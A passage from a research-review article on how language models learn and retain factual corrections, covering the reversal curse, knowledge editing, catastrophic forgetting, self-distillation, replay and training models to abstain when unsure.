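GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given those parents' names, it could name the child only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when asked who he was. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private individuals.

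Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, point out that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because most facts are rare. They greatly improved accuracy on reversed questions by training models on text in both directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data in another way and raised the accuracy of a model with a billion weights from near zero to 50%.

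These remedies may not give the model a single fact that it can use in either direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods that reduce the problem and found that each needed examples in which the model had to predict the missing name. The models appeared to store the two directions separately. If so, a model has to learn "Mill Bridge opened in 1937" and "the bridge that opened in 1937 is Mill Bridge" as two facts, though a person would learn them as one.

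### Remembering after one reading

Models can remember something without many repetitions, so the difficulty lies elsewhere. In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?* (2023), Jeremy Howard and Jonathan Whitaker of the research group fast.ai describe an odd pattern they saw while fine-tuning a model on multiple-choice science questions. They measured the model's loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The loss stayed fairly level within each later pass through the questions, but dropped suddenly when a new pass began, from about 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2. If this was the standard loss, the typical probability of the right answer rose from about 45% to 61% and then to over 82%.

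Howard and Whitaker suspected a bug, but other developers had seen the same thing with different software. In a follow-up experiment, Howard and Whitaker varied how strongly each question changed the weights. On the second pass, the model did better on questions that had changed the weights strongly on the first pass than on those that had changed them little. They concluded that the model was memorising questions after seeing them once.

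Meanwhile, the loss on new questions went up, because the model had become overconfident. In another run, its accuracy on new questions kept improving, so memorising did not stop it from learning more generally. The experiment was informal, and they presented their explanation as a hypothesis. They also worried about what it implies for corrections, since a model that has seen ten examples of a common pattern and then one exception may remember the exception too strongly.

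A model can also remember a fact and fail to produce it when the wording changes. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on facts in one wording gave 55% accuracy with new wordings, while training on ten wordings gave over 90%. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model in two stages to separate the fact from the wording. In the first stage, one copy trained on invented countries and capitals in five formats, including questions and dialogues, while the other trained on them only as statements. In the second stage, both learned new capitals from identical statements.

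Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for almost every new country. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", the copy trained only on statements got 0% right and the other got 97.7%. Neither copy's training included that format, and the first copy still got 0% after four times as much training on the new facts.

This is encouraging for learning from corrections, because the skill carried over from currencies to capitals, and even practice on wrong capitals helped. A large commercial model has seen facts in many formats, so it may generalize more from a correction stated once than these models did, which had at most 1.5 billion weights. But even after practice on five formats, the tested model got only 16.5% right when the prompt was "X's capital is".

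### Why a fact in the prompt goes further

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of facts with putting the whole training set in its prompt. On questions that reversed the facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, the fine-tuned model had near-zero accuracy, while the model with the facts in its prompt was almost always right. The model also did better with the facts in its prompt on syllogisms, such as inferring from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

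The likely reason is that the model retrieves a fact in its prompt differently from one in its weights. When the sentence "Mill Bridge opened in 1937" is in the prompt, attention can find it from either the name or the date, so a question that mentions 1937 can lead the model to the name. Training on the sentence only changes the weights to make "1937" more probable after words like "Mill Bridge opened in", without making "Mill Bridge" more probable after "1937".

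Models also struggle to infer consequences that combine two facts, for a related reason. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that learned two facts from separate documents completely failed to combine them unless they wrote out their steps. They sometimes succeeded when both facts were in the prompt, because attention could reach both at once. To combine facts stored in its weights without writing out its steps, a model has to look up one fact and use the result to look up the other, all in a single pass through its layers.

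*ImplicitHop* (2026) finds the same gap in DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. With the facts in the prompt, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions that required a chain of up to three facts. From memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of questions that required two, although they could recall every fact involved. Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell on longer chains. At six facts, Kimi dropped to 29% and the other two to chance.

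Reasoning should reduce this problem. A model that writes out its steps can write "Mill Bridge opened in 1937" before subtracting, which puts the fact in its context. The correction then only has to work for the original question. This fits the earlier TrapQA results, where more thinking helped some models use facts they knew. Reasoning helps less with the reversed question, because the model has to think of Mill Bridge before it can recall the date.

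Lampinen and colleagues also found that fine-tuning works somewhat better when a fact belongs to a larger body of knowledge. They invented a world of 110 categories, based on real animals and objects but with nonsense names, and fine-tuning on it gave better-than-chance accuracy on reversed questions. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, it can also use the wings to connect eagles to birds. Real facts usually have such connections, so tests on isolated, invented facts probably somewhat underestimate fine-tuning.

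### Training on the consequences

If a model can draw inferences from a fact in its prompt, a developer can have it write them down and then train on them. Lampinen and colleagues asked a model for rephrasings, reversals and links to other documents in the training set, then added these to the fine-tuning data. This raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals almost to the level reached when the facts were in the prompt, and on several other tests it worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. But the added data helped little with categories about which the training data gave only one fact.

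Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write better material for its own fine-tuning. Their system, SEAL, works in two loops. In the inner loop, Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage and lists its implications, a program fine-tunes the model on the list, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the model writes five lists for each of 50 passages, and the program trains it to write more lists like the one that led to the best answers for each passage. Two rounds of the outer loop gave the following results.

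| What the model trained on | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, although the model could understand the passages well when they were in its prompt. Training on SEAL's lists worked as well as training on lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, when there was one passage, and better when there were 200. Even so, SEAL removed only about a fifth of the original model's errors.

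The method also takes a lot of computation, because evaluating each list means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which took 30 to 45 seconds. It needs questions with known answers for every training passage, and a user who corrects a date doesn't supply those. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its prompt. They also found that later updates gradually erased what the model had learned from earlier ones.

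*New News* (2025) tried several kinds of training material on Qwen2.5-14B and found that questions and answers written by the model itself worked best. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes a larger version, in which a model writes news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that all support the new fact. This method can spread a correction widely, but without precautions the trained model also tends to bring up the fact in reply to unrelated questions.

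The effect of such training depends on which consequences the model writes down. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, trains on at most 30 generated statements per passage. These could easily cover the age of Mill Bridge in various years and the reversed form of the fact. They are less likely to cover whether the bridge is older than one in the next town, or who was mayor when it opened, because those depend on other facts that the model would have to recall while writing the statements.

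SEAL's test is also easier than correcting a false fact, because its passages contain information that the model mostly lacked. A model that has learned 1931 may also have stored a wrong age and a wrong mayor. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found that the model still gave the old answer in about a fifth of them.

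## What do many accumulated corrections do to the rest of the model?

Removing a large share of a model's mistakes could take thousands or millions of corrections, all to the same weights. Even a single ROME edit damaged other facts about the edited subject, and SEAL's later updates gradually erased earlier ones. The harm from one correction may be too small for a developer to notice by checking a few other answers, and still add up to a serious loss over many corrections.

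### Why one correction disturbs other answers

The same weights help a language model recall many different facts, spell words and do sums, so changing them for one purpose affects the others. Researchers call this interference.

Most training methods calculate a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how changing that weight would change the loss. They then move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a step of size η corrects example A. The loss on another example, B, then changes by roughly

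−η × (*g_A* · *g_B*),

where *g_A* and *g_B* are the gradients of the two examples, and the dot means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the products. If the sum is positive, the loss on B falls as well, so the correction transfers. If it is negative, the model gets worse at B. Transfer and interference are the same effect with opposite signs, and a method that stopped corrections from affecting anything else would prevent both.

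Small disturbances can accumulate. Suppose each ROME edit shifts the stored value for an unrelated subject by a thousandth of the correction's size. After 10,000 edits, the shifts would add up to ten full corrections if they were all in the same direction, but only about a tenth of one if their directions were random.

Pretraining mixes examples of every kind, so when one step harms an ability, later steps soon repair it. Corrections arrive one after another, without other examples to repair the harm they do. In the extreme case, the model loses earlier abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The lost knowledge may still be in the network, though. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites studies in which the interference was strongest in the layers that produce the output, and retraining those layers restored earlier abilities fairly easily.

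Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, an effect called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long series of image-recognition and reinforcement-learning problems. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than a network with very few layers. If this happened to a language model, each further correction would need more training than the last.

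Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us from Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models become slower to learn new material as training continues. Their models had 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, they trained a copy on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly it learned. The smallest model got slower from the first cycle onwards, while one with 83 million weights got slower only after the seventh. All the models eventually got slower. Larger models did so later, but the delay grew less than in proportion to their size.

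These amounts of training are far larger than a stream of corrections would involve. A million corrections of 1,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens, a fortieth of one cycle. If the amount of text is what matters, forgetting is the more urgent problem.

### Thousands of edits in a row

Researchers study accumulated damage by editing one fact after another in the same model and testing its general abilities along the way. An early study, *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024), found that most methods preserved the abilities of Llama2-7B for fewer than 20 edits, although a few did so for hundreds or thousands. Making 10,000 edits with ROME and two related methods completely disrupted the models' knowledge.

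*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024) gives one reason for the collapse. Accumulating edits raised the edited matrix's condition number, a measure of how much the matrix can magnify a small disturbance. Each new edit therefore did more harm than the one before.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that much of the damage comes from how editors add corrections. They made 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B, one at a time. MEMIT, which ignores earlier edits, and AlphaEdit, which partly accounts for them, had both failed after about 2,000 edits. But the model stayed usable when an editor calculated all 10,000 changes together.

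A developer can't wait for all the corrections to arrive before making any. Liu and colleagues therefore derived an update that makes one edit at a time and, in theory, reaches the same weights as calculating all the edits together. It keeps a running summary of the keys of earlier edits and uses it to adjust the whole matrix for each new edit.

They also proved upper limits on how large the edited weights can grow after *t* edits. Apart from constant factors, the added size is at most *t* for editors that ignore earlier edits, 1 + ln *t* for those that partly account for them, and 1 for the new method. At 10,000 edits, the limits are 10,000, about 10, and 1. The equivalence holds exactly only when the editor changes a single layer or treats each layer independently.

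Their results for the new method on Qwen3-8B, with edits from CounterFact, were:

| Measure | After 1,000 edits | After 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Edited questions answered as intended | 98.8% | 91.3% |
| Paraphrases answered as intended | 54.4% | 49.0% |
| Unrelated answers unchanged | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| General knowledge (the MMLU test) | 72.5% | 70.5% |

General knowledge held up well, but very few unrelated answers stayed the same. A model can apparently keep a good average score while many individual answers change, and a user would see some of those changes as new mistakes.

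Success on artificial edits may also not carry over to real ones. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) tested editing methods on large numbers of real changes to Wikidata. The methods did not scale well, and simpler approaches could do better, such as retrieving facts from outside the model or fine-tuning it repeatedly and merging the resulting versions.

### Writing to separate slots

Interference arises because different facts share weights, so one remedy is to give each fact a small set of weights that little else uses. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) did this with a model of 1.3 billion weights, replacing the feed-forward module in its middle layer with a memory of a million slots. Each token uses only the slots that match it best, 32 for each of four lookups.

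Training every slot that a new fact uses still causes forgetting, because some of those slots also help with grammar or general knowledge. The researchers therefore give each slot *i* a score,

score(*i*) = (share of the new fact's lookups that go to *i*) × ln(1,001 / (*b_i* + 1)),

where *b_i* is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero and so is the score. If none does, the share is multiplied by 6.9. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

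In the main test, Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, paraphrasing each one to fill a batch. Afterwards, the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, had fallen by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. The methods used different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight changes, but the sparse method also caused less forgetting when all of them used the same one.

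*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models, so developers may not have to train new ones from scratch. It again found little forgetting with sparse finetuning, while full fine-tuning severely damaged performance on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test.

The memory's capacity is a concern with larger numbers of corrections. At 500 slots per fact, 2,000 facts would be enough to change each of the million slots once, and a million facts would change each slot 500 times on average. Some facts need far fewer slots. The model could learn the name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* with 25, and at that rate the memory would hold 40,000 facts without overlap. Storing facts in separate slots may also limit how much a correction helps with related questions. The tests covered factual recall, not reasoning.

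### Staying close to the original model

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, meaning that it trains the model on answers the model has just produced. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. In reinforcement learning, the only feedback was whether the answer was right.

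They then gave the copies six unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on these tests. Copies trained with supervised fine-tuning could do equally well on the new task, but they lost much more of their earlier ability. The difference was largest for mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on the unrelated tests.

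The explanation in *RL's Razor* is that a new task usually has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)),

where π₀(*y*) and π(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after training.

In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network may name any even digit when it sees an even one, and any odd digit when it sees an odd one. Suppose that for one even digit it starts with a probability of 40% for "4", 10% for "0" and 50% for odd digits. Reinforcement learning rewards both even answers, so their probabilities grow in proportion, to 80% and 20%. The divergence from the original network is ln 2, or 0.69. If the label is always "0" in supervised training, the network moves to 100% for "0", with a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30. Both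 solutions are always right, but the supervised one is much further from the original.

Forgetting followed this distance closely. A version of the distance averaged over the original model's answers accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58% in the digit experiment. This result and the link that Liu and colleagues found between weight growth and collapse could both hold if weight growth matters mainly once it becomes extreme.

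Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved its abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, which also penalises mistakes. Supervised training that also penalised wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised training, so penalising mistakes was not what protected the model. In the digit experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original network's answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

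Reinforcement learning can only reward an answer that the model sometimes gives. If a model always gives 1931 as the year Mill Bridge opened, it never produces the correct answer, 1937, for training to reward. The method therefore works better for improving skills the model already has to some degree than for teaching it facts it has never learned.

### A model as its own teacher

Self-distillation fine-tuning keeps the advantage of training on the model's own answers but doesn't require the model to find the right answer first. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model in two roles. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives a worked answer.

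For Mill Bridge, the procedure would go as follows:

1. The student receives the question and answers "1931".
2. The teacher receives the question together with a correct answer that says 1937. It goes through the student's answer and gives its own probabilities at each token.
3. Where the student wrote 1931, the teacher gives most of its probability to 1937. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
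4. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves too, but more slowly.

The teacher usually answers much like the student because the two are almost the same model. On a tool-use task, the teacher's answers diverged from the original model's by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on chemistry questions. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. "Supervised plus repair" adds a second round of training in which the model learns from its original version on general prompts.

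| Training | Chemistry | Average of six earlier tests | Following instructions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 47.9 |
| Supervised | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 | 36.8 |
| Supervised plus repair | 66.0 | 60.2 | 52.9 | 45.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 46.5 |

Supervised training on correct chemistry answers made the model considerably worse at avoiding misconceptions, so a correction in one field can cause falsehoods in another. Self-distillation prevented most of this decline. The self-distilled model's average score fell by only one point, but it lost 7.5 points in following instructions, which a gain in programming partly offset.

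The advantage lasted when the researchers trained one model on chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn. With self-distillation, the model kept its earlier skills, while with supervised training it lost each one after moving to the next. But three skills are far fewer than the thousands of corrections in the editing experiments.

Self-distillation also helped the model apply new facts more broadly than supervised training did. After self-distillation on questions and answers about natural disasters of 2025, the model correctly answered 98% of indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year. After supervised training on the same material, it answered 80% correctly.

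The method needs about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. It scored lower than supervised fine-tuning on a model with 3 billion weights, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as beginning an answer with "Based on the text..." when there is no text. The researchers suppressed this by ignoring the first few tokens in training. They trained the model using expert answers, and leave learning from ordinary conversations, where users may be wrong, to future work.

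### Rehearsing old material

Replay, an older remedy, mixes examples from earlier training with the new ones. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (Bethune, Grangier and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights and found that forgetting largely stopped when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data came from pretraining.

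Their formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning is

*L* = *L*₀ + *A* × *D*^β / ((1 + *Bp*)*N*)^α + *E*,

where *L*₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, *D* the amount of new text, *N* the number of weights and *p* the share of old text. The other letters are constants for each subject area. Replay has the same effect in this formula as making the model 1 + *Bp* times larger. With 1% old text, the middle term falls by a factor of about 28 for mathematics exercises but only about 2 for Wikipedia articles, which resemble the pretraining text more and so cause less forgetting to begin with.

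Replay is simple and works with almost any training method. Lin and colleagues object that the material to replay keeps growing as a model learns, and that a modern model has been through several kinds of training, each of which would need its own examples. A model can also have a low average loss on old text and still have lost some rare facts.

### Does scale solve the problem?

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen, who also led the comparison between fine-tuning a model on facts and putting them in the prompt, argues that forgetting has eased as models have grown. He points out that developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage destroyed what the model had learned before.

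He attributes the improvement mainly to size and pretraining. In wider networks, gradients for different tasks tend to have fewer large entries and to overlap less, which brings the product *g_A* · *g_B* closer to zero. Pretrained models also forget less than models trained from scratch, and the benefit grows with size. Lampinen argues that larger models learn more because they can retain a rare pattern until it next appears in the data.

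The formula by Bethune and colleagues supports him, because forgetting falls as *N* rises, but other experiments don't. *RL's Razor* repeated supervised training on chemistry with models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. The larger models started with better general abilities, but none of the three could do well on chemistry without losing a substantial part of those abilities. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, larger models generally lost more ability than smaller ones after the same number of edits.

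The results may disagree because the experiments trained models to do different things. Bethune and colleagues trained their models to continue ordinary text, which is close to pretraining. Editing and supervised fine-tuning on a narrow task can move a model much further from its usual answers, whatever its size. Lampinen himself says that scale has reduced interference but not removed it, and he recommends limiting the KL divergence from the original model.

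He considers it a more serious weakness that earlier learning does too little to help later learning. This also affects how much damage builds up. If earlier corrections made later ones easier, or prevented some of the later mistakes, the model would need fewer updates and there would be less interference.

### How much harm can each correction do?

In the earlier example of a model with a million kinds of mistakes, frequencies are proportional to 1/*i*, so the *i*-th most common kind makes up 1/(14.39*i*) of all mistakes. Suppose the developer knows which kinds are most common and corrects them in order, from most to least common. Suppose also that each update does side damage, causing new mistakes equal to one millionth of the original total, scattered too thinly to find and fix.

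For the most common kinds of mistake, the side damage hardly matters. It exceeds the benefit once 1/(14.39*i*) falls below one millionth, after about the 69,500th kind. At that point, 18.5% of the original mistakes remain and the updates have added about 7%, totaling 25.5%. If the developer continued through all million kinds, the original mistakes would be replaced by an equal number of new ones.

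| New mistakes per update, as a share of the original total | Best point to stop | Original mistakes left | Total, including new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 6,950th kind | 34.5% | 41.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 69,500th kind | 18.5% | 25.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 695,000th kind | 2.5% | 9.5% |

Present experiments can't show which row is realistic. In Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, errors on the general knowledge test rose from 27.5% to 29.5% between the 1,000th and the 10,000th edit. If the edits caused this, each one added about eight millionths of the original number of errors, and the developer should stop after about 8,600 kinds, with a total of 40%. But the scores move in steps of half a point, which suggests that the test had only 200 questions. The rise would then be four more wrong answers, which could be chance. Damage of one millionth per edit would add only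 about half a wrong answer after 10,000 edits, too little for this test to detect.

The calculation is also simpler than reality. A developer wouldn't know the exact order of the mistakes, and the harm per update may grow as edits accumulate, as it did when the condition number rose. But some new mistakes would be common enough to find and correct.

Transfer again makes the biggest difference. If each update also fixed 99 other kinds of mistake of similar frequency, 10,000 updates would correct all one million kinds. If each update also introduced new mistakes equal to one millionth of the original total, the 10,000 updates would add 1% of that total.

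## Does training on its own false answers make a model more truthful?

Suppose a chatbot has never read when Mill Bridge opened and answers 1931. Correcting the date teaches it one fact, that the bridge opened in 1937. The chatbot could also learn something more general from the mistake, which is to say "I don't know" when it has no date for a bridge.

As with birthdays, only the habit of abstaining could help with other facts the model doesn't know. In the earlier example of a million kinds of mistake, that one habit could replace separate corrections for thousands of them. For this to work, the model's internal state must differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't. The features for familiar names that Anthropic found in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest that it does.

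When the model abstains, the user still doesn't learn when the bridge opened. If it learns to abstain on too many questions, it also withholds answers it would have got right.

### Supplying the missing facts

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *CEM*, used a model's mistakes to choose more text to train it on. They gave three models a multiple-choice test called Xiezhi and collected the questions each one got wrong. Another model named the topics behind those questions, and a program searched Wikipedia and Bing for text about them. The program discarded search results that contained both a question and its answer, so that the model couldn't memorise the answers. The researchers then trained each model on 25,000 of the texts, along with questions it had already got right and exercises in finding answers in a passage.

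Accuracy on Xiezhi rose by 13 to 30 percentage points. It also rose by 4 to 11 points on two other Chinese tests, whose questions were not used to choose the texts. Choosing texts based on the models' mistakes seems to have helped, because even the simplest version of the method beat training on broadly related Wikipedia text for all three models.

Llama3-8B's rise from 25% to 55% on Xiezhi is the largest gain but the least certain. Before training, the model scored 23% and 26% on the other two tests, about what random guessing would score with four options, so it may have learned both the facts and how to take such tests. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure for three rounds with another model, its reasoning and mathematics got worse unless they mixed in old examples. The tests had no "I don't know" option, so the results don't show whether the models guessed less.

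Other work suggests that learning missing facts can cause false answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues first tested which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already had. They put each question to the model with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They called a fact unknown if none of the 170 was right, and highly known if the most likely answer was right all ten times.

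They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, so stopping early did little harm. With longer training, it did worse on new questions as it learned more of the unknown facts. The following formula fits their results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of it lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4 points. The measured fall between the best stopping point and the end of training was from 43.0% to 38.8%.

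Accuracy fell most when every training fact was unknown. In that case, the model got 56% of highly known test facts right at the end of training, compared with 96% when the researchers stopped early. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to produce answers not based on its existing knowledge.

### Why new facts damage old ones

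Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation against two others in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question that the model got right before fine-tuning.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it already knew. Accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training set had only known facts.

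The model might have learned to answer whether or not it had the relevant facts, as the 2024 paper suggested. It might have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts might have interfered with similar old ones. To find out, the researchers taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

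Training on a million places with realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on a million codes lowered it by at most 4. The first two explanations predict similar damage from both sets, because each set trains the model to answer questions about unfamiliar places and takes up room in the model. In a smaller experiment with partly realistic names, the damage was greater when the model's internal representation of the new names was closer to that of real cities.

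This fits ROME's picture of the model as a lookup table that stores each fact under a key for its subject. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the output for Milan towards Greece in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The key for a code overlaps very little with Milan's.

The main remedy they tested is a form of self-distillation. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model, saved after one pass through the known facts. As the model learns the new facts, training penalises it if the probabilities it assigns to answers are very different from the teacher's. Unlike the teacher in the version described earlier, this one doesn't see the right answer.

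| Training | Facts known before, still right | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | 95.8% | None in the training set |
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Changing only the attention weights | 93.1% | 1.0% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | Within 1.5 points of standard |

Changing only the attention weights protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, so it can't be used to teach corrections. Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while retaining old ones. In training on 15,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak with self-distillation, compared with 7.4 points with standard fine-tuning.

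Supplying missing facts is therefore less risky than it seemed in 2024, at least for models of up to 8 billion weights, the largest that Kaplan and colleagues tested. But they measured only whether the model lost facts it already had. A habit of guessing would also show up on questions the model could never answer, so fine-tuning on unknown facts could still encourage such guesses.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

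Examples that teach a model to say "I don't know" have to match what that model knows. It learns to withhold an answer it knows if the example says "I don't know", and it may learn to guess if the example gives a right answer it doesn't know. Developers therefore first test which questions the model can answer. In a method called R-Tuning, they keep the right answers to those questions and replace the rest with "I don't know".

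Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half of the facts were unknown. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The table shows these results per 1,000 questions.

| Training examples for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 430 | 570 | 0 | 43.0% |
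| "I don't know" | 363 | 224 | 413 | 61.8% |

The model's wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4% of all questions (346 fewer), and its correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% (67 fewer). It abstained on 41.3% of questions, up from zero.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *k*, the first model scores 430 − 570*k* and the second 363 − 224*k*. The second is better when *k* is above 67/346, or about 0.19, so abstention training was worthwhile here if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good. More than a third of the answers the second model gave were still wrong.

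The labels that mark questions as known or unknown can also be unreliable. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and called the question unknown if none was right. A model that guessed someone's birthday evenly among 365 dates would have about a 50% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries, and the birthday would then count as known. A real model's guesses are less evenly spread, but the problem remains for any question with few plausible answers.

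### Does abstention carry over to other questions?

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a stricter rule in their method, CASAL. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted a question as known if at least seven were right and unknown if at least seven were wrong. They left out the rest.

CASAL then trains the model's internal activity rather than its text:

1. Record the activity *a*(*x*) in one chosen layer at the last token of each question *x*.
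2. Average the activity separately for the unknown and the known questions, giving *ā_u* and *ā_k*.
3. Set a target for each unknown question by moving its activity further from the known ones: *t*(*x*) = *a*(*x*) + α(*ā_u* − *ā_k*), where α sets the size of the move. Known questions move the opposite way.
4. Train that one layer to produce the targets.

CASAL relies on the model's existing tendency to decline when its internal activity resembles its activity on questions whose answers it doesn't know. The training never uses a written "I don't know". With 640 training questions, CASAL reduced false answers at least as much as the usual fine-tuning methods did with 12,800.

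Yang and colleagues tested whether the change carried over to questions from other sources. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wrong answers to unknown questions | Refusals on known questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia part | TriviaQA, web part | 50.7% → 32.4% | 7.9% → 11.7% |
| PopQA, first group | PopQA, second group | 74.4% → 23.4% | 18.2% → 19.1% |
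| TriviaQA | EntityQA | 50.7% → 11.7% | 12.9% → 13.8% |

The most impressive-looking drop, on EntityQA, may start from a miscopied figure, because the error rate and accuracy before training match those for the web part of TriviaQA to two decimal places. The comparison with other methods doesn't depend on that figure. After ordinary supervised training on TriviaQA, the model gave wrong answers to 23.1% of EntityQA's unknown questions and refused 29.8% of the known ones, both higher rates than with CASAL.

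This is the far transfer that correcting a single fact can't provide. But it is still transfer between short factual questions, and Yang and colleagues leave long answers and reasoning models to future work. Excluding the questions in between also makes the task easier, because deciding whether to answer is hardest for those questions.

### Penalising errors more than abstentions

Reinforcement learning can train on a model's false answers without anyone labelling questions in advance. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to a question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. Abstaining therefore becomes more likely when the other sampled answers are all wrong, and less likely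 when they are all right.

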